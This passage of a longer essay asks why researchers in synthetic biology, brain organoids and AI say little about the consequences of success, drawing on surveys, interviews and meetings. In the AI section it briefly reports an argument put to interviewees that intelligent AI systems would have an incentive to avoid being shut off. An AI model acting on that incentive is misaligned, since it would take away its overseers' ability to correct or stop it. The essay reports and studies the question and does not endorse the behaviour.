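Some founders of synthetic biology, who promised to "make biology easier to engineer", were willing to talk about danger. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, examined a 2003 report that one of them, Drew Endy, had written to attract money from US government agencies. The report's three main conclusions included that biological technology posed "a danger on par with any past experience" and that synthetic biology would advance science while reducing the danger. Marris and colleagues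 argued that such talk helped the field by emphasizing the technology's power and making its founders look responsible.

In *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argued that the danger of terrorists using synthetic biology was exaggerated. They listed the claim that the field makes biology easy for terrorists among five "myths", meaning misleading assumptions that people repeat without evidence, though each contains some truth. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. A terrorist with a published genome and a machine for making DNA would still lack it. They pointed out that even professional laboratories were struggling with every stage of the engineering.

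At a workshop the three held in London in February 2014, social scientists began by explaining how the need for tacit knowledge had hampered weapons programs. Synthetic biologists replied that engineering would remove such obstacles, and one promised that future colleagues would be spared the hardships of molecular biology. When the biosecurity experts said this was exactly what worried them, some of the synthetic biologists made more modest claims. One noted that although airplanes are built from standard parts, few people on the street could build one that flies.

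The two accounts cannot both be fully true, because useful and dangerous microbes both become easier to make if engineering removes the need for skill, and both remain hard to make if it doesn't. Playing down the danger therefore meant playing down the power that had attracted the funding. Marris and colleagues thought the scientists switched between the two accounts without noticing. But some of the contradiction may have been honest disagreement, since several people were speaking, and Endy, who wasn't there, did not play down the danger. When Marris argued on Twitter that no team in the field's student competition could reconstruct a virus, Endy called this wishful thinking.

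Even Endy seems to have adapted to his audience. Marris and colleagues cite the historian Luis Campos, who found that around 2010 Endy moved from revolutionary language to playing down the field's novelty and risk when he dealt with people in power. A researcher who says little about the consequences of success may therefore be hiding a danger, or may be more accurately describing a technology that earlier speeches had oversold. Only evidence about what the technology can do will show which, because the researcher's words can be the same in either case.

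### Mirror life

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, is hard to explain if fear of alarming the public governs what biologists say. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms.

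Because of that difference, immune systems might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, since they recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If researchers succeeded in making one and it could find enough food, it might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

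Some of the scientists who gave the warning, including Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had hoped to make mirror cells. They said they were at first unsure whether such bacteria were feasible or would be harmful, and became convinced of both by examining the evidence with specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields. They seem to have been silent earlier because they had not thought the question through. They spoke when they did because they believed that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, which left time to stop before anyone built one.

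The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria handled the risk of hype with some care. Because their warning was also a forecast, they published a technical report of about 300 pages that set out what researchers would still have to achieve to make such bacteria. Their request was also narrow. They said funders should refuse to support the creation of mirror bacteria, but that research on mirror-image molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, should continue.

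Scientists responded largely by holding meetings, including conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. They disagreed about where limits should begin. A mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would let a laboratory make mirror proteins efficiently, could help chemists produce drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Researchers who wanted to use it for drugs had reason to worry about restrictions meant to prevent mirror cells.

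The warning about mirror cells was easier to give than the one Smalley wanted Drexler to stop giving. Few careers depended on building a mirror cell, and the scientists could abandon that goal and keep the rest of their field. Drexler's critics could not have reached the same compromise with him, because he wanted to build the machine he warned about.

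## How has concern about hype affected debate over lab-grown brain tissue?

In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, a ten-year program best known for its aim of simulating a human brain on a computer. Its leader, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that he could build such a simulation within ten years. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's narrow aims and management and threatening a boycott. Many critics thought the simulation was premature, and they objected publicly to the inflated promise. The project changed its leadership the next year and turned toward shared data and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

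Researchers who grow neural organoids have complained about hype too, but many of them have also discussed what would follow if their own work succeeded.

### A better model of the brain

To make an organoid, scientists usually take skin or blood cells from a donor, return them to an embryo-like state and guide them to become brain tissue, and the cells then organize themselves. In The New York Times, Zimmer (2025) described organoids at Paola Arlotta's Harvard laboratory that are no bigger than peppercorns, contain up to two million cells and have lived for seven years. The neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a child in kindergarten. Arlotta still insists on calling them organoids, not brains, "because they're no such thing".

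Researchers can also join several organoids into an "assembloid". Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford linked four of them to model the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. When the team exposed the first organoid to the molecule that makes chiles hot, signals traveled through all four. A mutation that makes people unusually sensitive to pain made the organoids fire more in sync.

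This assembloid lacks the circuits that make pain unpleasant, so it can carry a pain signal without anything being hurt. But a scientist trying to understand why pain is unpleasant would need to add those circuits, and it would then be much harder to say that nothing was suffering.

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who studies bioethics, estimated in Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* that an assembloid of 20 organoids could be about as big as a mouse brain. He said people were "pretty damn sure that mice feel pain". Size alone would not make the tissue feel anything, because a mouse's brain is also organized in a particular way and connected to a body. But regulators oversee painful experiments on mice, while Greely noted that nobody is responsible for overseeing organoids as such.

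### Did neurons in a dish become sentient?

The field's best-known dispute over hype concerned DishBrain, a single layer of brain cells that was simpler than an organoid. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* that the cells had learned to play the computer game Pong. The cells came from human stem cells or rodent embryos, and numbered about 800,000 according to the experiment's press release, Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*.

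*Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, describes cells grown on an array of electrodes. A computer sent signals about the ball to one region of the layer and used the activity of another region to move the paddle. It then gave or withheld electrical stimulation depending on how the game had gone, and the cells' activity changed in response.

Few neuroscientists would be surprised that neurons adapt to feedback. Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre (2022), called the work "super cool" but said the results were no surprise, and assured the public that this was not science-fiction intelligence in a dish. The word "sentience" was more controversial. Thirty scientists replied in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended the "widespread negative reaction"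 among scientists and challenged the main claim, that a layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, denied that they had meant to oversell anything. They had taken the word "sentience" from the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things organize themselves, which gives technical meanings to several everyday words. "Surprise", for example, is a measure of information. They said they had intended their use of "sentience" to be "deflationary" and had defined it in the published paper.

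*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* distinguishes two uses of the word. Some people mean only that something responds to its surroundings, and others mean that it has experiences which feel good or bad. Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, evidently meant the first, since he told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness. In that sense, the claim is modest and has no obvious moral consequences. But a paper's title was a poor place to use the word if he and his colleagues wanted to make it less exciting, because many people who see a title never read the definitions.

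Kagan and colleagues made a stronger argument when they said that discussing future applications is not "inherently 'overselling'". If it were, nobody could discuss the consequences of success without hype. But Balci and colleagues objected mainly to a claim about what the cells had already done.

### Organoid intelligence

In 2023 Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues proposed a new field called "organoid intelligence". Smirnova (2023) described using organoids to study learning and memory, and eventually connecting networks of them to sensors and computers. The idea is attractive partly because brains use very little energy to process information, while AI data centers use a great deal.

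The results so far are modest. In 2023 Feng Guo's team at Indiana University converted recordings of eight people saying two vowels into electrical signals and sent them to an organoid. The team trained an ordinary computer to guess the vowel from the organoid's response, and the computer did fairly well after two days of training. Guo told Zimmer that the remaining obstacles were typical engineering problems. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the attempt to rival silicon was "fundamentally misguided" because neurons evolved to do specific biological tasks.

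The companies entering the field have been less restrained. One, Biological Black Box, claims to be building "a new computing life form". Pașca complained to Zimmer that "the P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done" and called it "ludicrous" to attribute intelligence to cells in a dish.

STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025) reported that other pioneers of the field shared his irritation and feared that such claims would cause a backlash. They had developed organoids to study psychiatric and developmental disorders, and had a reputation to protect. They may also have had a rival for money and attention, since STAT reported that the National Science Foundation and DARPA had put millions of dollars into organoid computing. But their complaint was specific, and the modest results from Guo's laboratory suggest that they were right about the publicity.

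Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, wanted scientists to drop the term "organoid intelligence". They argued that organoids lack the structure needed for intelligence, and that treating electrical activity as a sign of sentience mistakes one component of a mind for the whole. They also feared that exaggerated claims would cause public distrust and burdensome regulation. As a warning, they cited Chile, where early speculation about mind-reading devices had contributed to a constitutional provision on "neurorights" that they thought might hold back research.

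This is the closest the organoid debate comes to an argument for silence. The part about regulation, like Robert Atkinson's argument about AI funding, would apply even if the speculation turned out to be correct. But Nestor and Wilson spent much of their article explaining why organoids are not sentient, and they accepted that better engineering might partly overcome the present limits, so they were not hiding a danger they believed in. Dropping the term would not remove the moral question either, because a computer made of human neurons would raise it whatever it was called.

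### The 2025 Asilomar meeting

Pașca and Greely brought about 70 scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, editors and journalists to Asilomar in November 2025, fifty years after the conference there on genetic engineering. Brie Linkenhoker, who designed the meeting, wrote its report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, which followed in September 2026. As the participants had agreed, she quoted them without names, so readers cannot tell how many people held each opinion or whether the scientists differed from the ethicists.

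Participants complained about headlines announcing that scientists had grown "mini-brains", and about stories that invoked Frankenstein. In her report, Linkenhoker also placed some of the blame on researchers, who may oversell their findings to win money or advance their careers, and on university press offices, which have an incentive to emphasize dramatic possibilities. She wrote that exaggerated claims, such as having created sentience in organoids, hurt the whole field's credibility, give patients false hope and cause unwarranted fear.

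They also feared that if much of the public came to oppose the research, it could lose funding, face a ban or continue "under a cloud of suspicion". Patient advocates, who did not want the research to slow down, worried that an ethical failure could derail it. Claire Marris found the same fear of public alarm among synthetic biologists, but here the participants concluded that scientists should talk to the public more. They proposed public forums, research on what people actually worry about, and better information about what organoids can and cannot do.

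To address hype itself, they discussed whether an oversight body should advise scientists on how to describe their work. Journals could set rules for press releases, and editors and researchers could correct misleading coverage. These proposals would limit claims about results without forbidding anyone to ask where the research might lead.

Prabhune (2025), in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, reported that a few people at one session still thought scientists should educate the public out of its concerns. John Evans, a sociologist who had surveyed public opinion, warned them not to steer people's answers with strategically chosen names or questions. He had found that many people worry that tissue keeps a connection to the person who donated it.

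Changing how people write about organoids will take time. In October 2026, a month after the report appeared, the scientific publisher Frontiers published an announcement titled *Mini brain organoids 'reading' Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026). The quotation marks around "reading" suggest that someone knew the word was too strong. Three organoids together had done better than one at a Braille encoding task, and the researchers weren't sure why.

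### Too early to worry, or time to start watching?

Scientists have good reasons to doubt that present organoids feel anything. According to the Asilomar report, organoids lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted into an animal, they also have no sense organs, no way of acting on the world and no body to regulate. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* compares organoids with pieces of brain that surgeons remove from patients. These pieces can be larger and far more mature, and may have helped to store memories, yet people generally regard them as unconscious.

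These reasons apply less strongly to future organoids, because researchers are already trying to remove some of the limits. Arlotta is adding cells like those in the retina so that organoids can respond to light. Others are trying to grow blood vessels in organoids, which would let them become larger.

Comparisons with animals are also uncertain. Some scientists now think honeybees may be conscious, and the Asilomar report estimates that the largest organoids have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee. But Nestor and Wilson give only 100,000 to 200,000, while *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refers to tens of millions. Even an exact count would not settle whether an organoid could be conscious, since a bee's neurons are organized to control the bee's body.

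Wood and colleagues think the skeptics are too confident. Heart organoids begin to beat once they are mature enough, and brain organoids develop networks and rhythms without anyone designing them, so they ask skeptics to justify the claim that consciousness alone won't appear. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says organoids can never be conscious, but less fair to someone who says only that today's aren't. Researchers can see a heart organoid beat, but nobody agrees on what they would need to observe to detect consciousness.

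They also suggested that scientists and philosophers had defended the research "perhaps fearing" that concern about consciousness would bring restrictions. If so, some of the skepticism might be a kind of concealment. But they offered no testimony to support this, and the best available interviews are evidence against it.

For *Human cerebral organoids*, Lavazza and Chinaia (2023) confidentially interviewed 21 scientists who worked with organoids. At least 17 doubted that current organoids could be conscious, and none reported personal ethical worries about the work. One compared organoids to "something you take out of your nose". Most did not expect ethical debate to slow research, though between four and nine expressed some concern that it might. Several were more worried about the term "mini-brains", and one said that people in the field were publishing "too much rubbish".

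In private, these scientists held much the same view as their colleagues express in public, which is evidence against a hidden fear about organoids. But the sample is small, and many of the researchers Lavazza and Chinaia invited never replied. Those most nervous about the subject may have been the least willing to discuss it, though some researchers may have been too busy to reply.

Scientists who think it is too early to worry can either do nothing or watch for changes. In its 2021 guidelines, the International Society for Stem Cell Research exempted brain organoids from specialized ethical review because, according to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, it saw "no biological evidence" of consciousness or pain. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who worked on the guidelines, recalled in Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates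 unease* that "we had a let's wait and see attitude". By the Asilomar meeting, he thought the field had reached the point of concern rather quickly.

Participants at Asilomar proposed regularly comparing organoids with simple animals that show evidence of sentience. Scientists would look for sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. Some combination of size, complexity and function would then trigger a mandatory ethical review.

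A person can support such monitoring and still think that today's organoids feel nothing. Guo-li Ming, an organoid researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said it was too soon to worry about consciousness but that scientists "definitely need some guidelines". Hyun argued that today's assembloids are too simple to suffer. He was more concerned that a larger assembloid might remember pain signals and dread their return, or that the big arrays of organoids intended for computing might develop some features of a brain.

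Nobody knows where to set the trigger. The Asilomar report leaves that question to a separate academic discussion and recommends that work on practical guidelines should not normally wait for it. Those guidelines would cover transplants into animals, donors' consent, misuse, communication and the move to medical treatment, but not the welfare of the organoids themselves. This order is reasonable because an animal with a human transplant can already suffer. But it also means that the hardest question about success could be discussed for years without affecting any experiment.

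### Why the worry did not silence them

At Asilomar, people who feared inflated claims spent much of three days discussing how they would recognize sentience. If fear of hype simply kept researchers quiet about success, we would expect them to have avoided the subject. Collins noted in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that Pașca, Greely and others first called for guidelines in 2018, five years before organoid intelligence was proposed, so the meeting was not a late response to the computing companies.

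Part of the explanation may be that the participants objected to claims about what organoids already do, such as the claim that cells in a dish are intelligent. Someone can reject those claims and still ask what people would owe to a future organoid that could suffer. The participants also believed that public trust would protect their funding, which gave them a practical reason to talk. Collins reported a broad feeling at the meeting that firm prohibitions could delay treatments, so they could raise the question without having to give up their research. Scientists might be less open if the answer were likely to be that they should stop.

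The people at the meeting had also agreed to spend three days on ethics, so they can't represent everyone in hundreds of laboratories. The case shows that researchers can fear hype and still speak openly, but not how many do.

Researchers can also discuss the consequences of success while making bold claims about their prospects. In May 2026 researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and their partners showed potential supporters an organoid that was learning to balance a virtual pole on a cart. UC Santa Cruz's *The frontier of brain science* (2026) declared that the technology to truly understand the human brain was "almost here", with working prototypes possible within two years. David Haussler, who leads the university's genomics institute, told the guests he wanted to engage with "the question of what happens if we succeed", which David Krueger said AI researchers had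 stopped asking by 2012. At this event, the question helped to introduce a request for partners and money. The guests then discussed the dangers, including what might happen when advanced AI interacts with human brain tissue.

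## Do researchers name fear of hype, or do other reasons explain their silence better?

Stuart Russell told the charity evaluator GiveWell why so few of his colleagues paid attention to the long-term risks of AI. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), list his reasons under four headings. Under "perceived seriousness", he said that people associated the subject with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Under "defensiveness", he said that researchers who were deeply invested in AI's benefits sometimes took talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology. "Opportunity costs" meant that thinking about abstract risks took time away from current projects, and "lack of cohesion" meant that no international organization offered the field definitive guidelines on ethics. The notes separately list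 a fifth reason as the key obstacle, which was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the question rigorously.

Fear of hype is not on the list, though two of the reasons are close to it. A subject that colleagues don't take seriously can damage a researcher's reputation, and a defensive researcher may want to protect the field from public alarm. Neither reason involves a worry about promising too much. Russell mentioned funding only to say that DARPA and the National Science Foundation were unlikely to pay for work on AI risk until somebody had developed the framework. Researchers might therefore avoid the subject because it brought in no money, without fearing that they would lose existing grants.

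Russell had some experience to go on when he described other researchers' motives. He ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that few of his colleagues wanted to discuss where major advances might eventually lead. But he was describing people he disagreed with, so researchers' own accounts of their motives are better evidence.

### What computer scientists say

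*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. Nine worked mainly in AI or closely related areas. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten admitted they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They usually considered the consequences when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project.

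The interviewees mainly blamed the lack of an established method and the pressure to publish quickly. One described the temptation to keep going and get the results rather than stop to think about consequences. These reasons closely match two of Russell's, the missing framework and the opportunity costs, although Do and colleagues asked different people a somewhat different question nine years later.

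None of the quoted interviewees named hype as a reason for silence. Two mentioned funding, but not as something they might lose by speaking. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". The other said that grant applicants usually describe the effects of their work positively to win money, which is a reason to make promises. Two others had discovered harmful effects after publishing and thought reporting them might hurt their careers, though both were willing to do it.

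Many interviewees also thought their research was too preliminary to do much harm. One said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". Earlier disappointments may have taught the field this modesty, but the interviewees seem to have believed what they said.

The study was mostly about the harms of particular products, such as offensive content or surveillance. A researcher who talks freely about those might still avoid discussing superhuman machines. Do and colleagues warned that interviewees may have exaggerated their concern because they knew that people blame researchers who show none.

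Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked researchers directly about advanced AI. In a talk, Gates (2022) presented interim results from 86 interviews with researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. When asked what the world would look like in at least 50 years, most had never thought that far ahead. Gates found this understandable because nobody gives them an incentive to do so. Only about 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

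Gates then put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Many accepted the first argument, but fewer the second. Some said that engineers wouldn't design systems that way or that people could physically stop them. Others thought misuse was a bigger problem.

These researchers seem to have been working through an argument that was new to them. Gates interviewed 97 people in all. When asked again five or six months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That would be surprising if they had examined the question long before and kept their conclusions to themselves.

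Researchers brought up hype in the interviews, but as a problem for AI rather than a reason for keeping quiet. Some listed another AI winter among the risks of AI, and many were frustrated that the public thought about AI in terms of the Terminator.

The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so nobody could have declined in order to avoid that subject. But Gates said in an online discussion of the project that the response rate was very low and biased the sample toward friendly people, who may also be more willing than most to discuss speculative ideas.

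### Scientists who admit to self-censorship

A study of American health researchers suggests that researchers are willing to tell an interviewer when they keep quiet to protect their funding. In 2003 a Republican congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior, and lost in the House by two votes. A few months later a congressional aide accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, most of them on sex, drug use and HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and canceled none.

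For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and received survey answers from 82, about half of those she contacted. Among the survey respondents, 51% had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one explained. Another 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people changed careers, including one who left academic research.

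More than half of the researchers described themselves as nervous, fearful or even "paranoid", but only about a third thought the controversy had made them less likely to get NIH money. Kempner attributed the difference to their belief that they could keep their funding as long as they censored themselves.

This is good evidence that scientists who fear for their funding will hide part of what they do, even if nobody has lost a grant. It also shows that they will admit it to a sociologist. That makes it more significant that nobody in Do and colleagues' interviews is reported as saying anything similar. But Kempner had a better chance of hearing such admissions, because she asked people how a particular controversy had changed their work. Her subjects also faced a more definite threat than a researcher who fears hype. Politicians had attacked their grants by name and complained that the research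 was unworthy of public money, not that researchers had overpromised.

Many of the changes were also superficial. Researchers who deleted "sex workers" from an abstract often kept studying sex workers, much as AI researchers in the 1980s kept building the same programs under other names. A field can therefore look more silent in its public documents than it is.

### Talking to journalists

Scientists come closest to naming fear of hype when they talk about the press. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* describes fear of inaccurate or over-hyped coverage as a common barrier to communicating research. In a survey of 1,354 epidemiologists and stem-cell researchers in five countries, 90% were concerned about being misquoted and 80% about how unpredictable journalists were, according to CORDIS's *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive,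 survey reveals*.

These scientists worried about what other people would do with their words. That worry could silence someone who doesn't intend to exaggerate, but it applies to every subject. A stem-cell researcher who fears being misquoted has as much reason to avoid discussing last month's experiment as the distant future of medicine.

Despite this worry, almost two thirds of them had given at least one interview in the previous three years. Their latest experience with the media left 57% mostly pleased and 6% mostly dissatisfied. Almost half said that media work had helped their careers, and 3% said that it had mostly hurt them. Scientists who expected the worst may have avoided journalists, so these figures probably make the press look a little better than it is. Still, 90% saw a danger and only 3% reported mostly harm, which suggests that scientists overestimate the risk of speaking.

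Scientists in Germany seemed more reluctant to appear in the news media after the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Trust undone*, Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler (2026) surveyed 4,089 of them in 2023 and found that their willingness to do so averaged 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who trusted journalists less were less willing, but trust explained only about 8% of the variation, and Marcinkowski and colleagues did not ask the scientists for their reasons. Several researchers interviewed for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* said earlier misrepresentation had made them careful with the media.

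Experts on brain imaging have expressed something closer to fear of public alarm than fear of hype. *Can It Read My Mind?* found that they were less troubled than the public by the ethics of wider uses of the technology, but worried that exploitative uses would cause a backlash and then too much regulation. Most of them did not engage regularly with the media. Their worry about a backlash may explain this, but they may also have lacked opportunities.

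### What researchers write

Researchers write papers to satisfy reviewers, so their papers tend to reflect what the field expects and are unlikely to reveal hidden worries. Abeba Birhane and colleagues analyzed 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and found that only 1% discussed any potential negative effects. The study forms part of Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

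The same papers said little about benefits to society, and only 15% explained how the project was connected to a social need. Fear of public alarm would not explain this, because it gives researchers no reason to keep quiet about benefits. Fear of overpromising might explain it, but so might the convention that a technical paper is about a technique. Someone who has found a slightly faster way to train a network doesn't usually feel obliged to discuss its effects on society.

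In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), the statement did not count toward the page limit, so authors didn't have to give up space for it. Because every author had to discuss their paper's effects on society, nobody could accuse them of self-importance for doing so.

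In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. About 10% of the papers effectively declined to provide one, for instance by stating that it was "not applicable". Among theoretical papers, which the conference had explicitly allowed to do this, 25% declined. The average statement was 169 words, about one paragraph. The longest was 4,337 words, for OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative".

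Most researchers could write something about the effects of their work once they had to, which suggests that habit and a lack of incentives explain much of the earlier silence. The comparison is rough, because Birhane and colleagues looked only at highly cited papers and many of the 2020 statements may have mentioned no serious harm. The statements also often dealt with established subjects such as privacy, fairness and robustness, and an author who is comfortable discussing those may still be afraid to discuss what would happen if the field succeeded.

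Authors had a more immediate reason for caution than fear of hype, because reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that, of the 13 papers that went to ethics advisers, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact statement or removed problematic data. Very few papers went to advisers, but an author who didn't know that might have preferred not to draw attention to a danger. Ashurst and colleagues thought that authors had incentives to play down harm and few incentives to think hard about it. One of Do and colleagues' interviewees described such statements as something researchers do to get published.

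The next year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors discussed potential negative effects on society.

### Perhaps they don't believe it

Many researchers may not be worried about extinction. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), by a team led by University College London, reports 3,718 researchers' answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the effect on jobs.

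Hype came up more often than extinction, at 5.1%. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or consider it evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". This is the clearest evidence that hype bothers AI researchers. But researchers can be annoyed by other people's exaggerations without being afraid to speak, and the survey had no question about what respondents avoided saying.

Another large survey seems to show the opposite. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

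The two results are compatible. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 60% chance that it will ruin public debate. Asked what worries them most, they may well answer misinformation, and so would not be counted among the people worried about extinction. Asked for a probability of extinction, they would be counted in the half who said 5% or more. If every AI researcher thought this way, there could be nobody counted as worried about extinction in the first survey, even though everybody in the second gave it a substantial chance.

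An open question also records what comes to mind, while Grace raised extinction with people who might not have thought about it for months. Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, had to decide what counted as existential risk. Related answers went into separate categories, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of them to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some answers may belong to more than one category. Some of those answers were not about catastrophe, such as one that merely called AGI "the most interesting one".

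Several researchers criticized Grace's survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part because he thought many questions adopted the perspective of people who expect doom. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. A researcher might see a 50% chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. That researcher thinks the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%, but would answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine will exist.

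Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted answering the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that Grace and her colleagues had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were the most likely to reply. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part.

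Grace answered that her team had responded to earlier criticism by inviting more people and including more conferences. She thought at least one survey should ask about extinction, though not only about that. She also pointed out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

Dietterich was probably right that few respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. A person who has never thought about extinction may pick 5% because it sounds small without being zero. But the figure has been fairly stable. As Gates noted in the 2022 talk, a 2016 survey of researchers also found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, though that question was about machines that could do every task better than people.

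Many AI researchers seem to think that extinction from AI is possible but unlikely, and worry more about other things. They will seldom mention it, and if asked how likely it is, will give a surprising number without having hidden anything. This explains more of the silence than fear of hype does. Respondents to the UCL-led survey could have named extinction at little risk to themselves, since Karanam quoted them without names, and about 126 of the 3,718 did. If fear of hype had been suppressing a widespread worry, many more should have named it.

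Those 126 people still matter, because fear of hype can silence only researchers who are worried. A survey of the whole field provides very little evidence about how a small minority behaves.

### Two famous changes of mind

Yoshua Bengio played down the risk on the radio after *Superintelligence* appeared, but began to warn about it in 2023. He has since said that he had known the arguments for some time but thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, until he saw from ChatGPT how far the technology had come. He also said that wanting to feel good about his work had been a psychological obstacle, and that it was painful to consider that the work might be dangerous.

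The first reason is sincere disbelief, at least about timing. The second resembles the defensiveness on Russell's list, except that Bengio was protecting his own peace of mind more than the field's reputation. Such avoidance is hard to detect, even with an anonymous survey, because someone who turns away from an unpleasant thought never forms a worry to report. Bengio gave this explanation years later, and people can misjudge their former motives, but he had little to gain from admitting that he had looked away.

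Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, left Google in May 2023. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He was 75 and also felt too old for detailed technical work. Like Bengio, he had recently changed his mind about timing, and no longer thought it would take 30 to 50 years or more for machines to become smarter than people.

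Hinton stayed silent for most of his career because he thought the danger was remote, and for a short time at the end out of consideration for his employer. Neither man gave fear of sounding boastful as his reason.

### Employers

An employee who doesn't mind being accused of hype may still keep quiet because a contract forbids disclosure or they could lose their job for speaking. Employer control is therefore a separate cause of silence, and it has become more important as the most advanced research has moved into companies.

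The problem is older than today's AI companies. Do and colleagues noted that Rob Kling's book *Computerization and Controversy* described how employers' power can stop programmers from discussing ethical problems in what they are building.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies. Some feared retaliation, and several signed anonymously.

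These employees had a concern and said their employers were stopping them from voicing it. No comparable group of researchers has blamed fear of hype for its silence. But the letter was a list of demands to companies, so the signatories had little occasion to mention other reasons for keeping quiet. A company can also have good reasons to protect sensitive information, though it can use those reasons as a pretext.

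Employees may become careful without seeing anyone punished, as Kempner's health researchers did even though no grants had been canceled. Fear of hype is less likely to explain why people hide what a company has found out about its own models. Someone who has watched a model misbehave in a test can report it without speculating about the distant future, but may have no right to describe the test.

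### How to separate the causes

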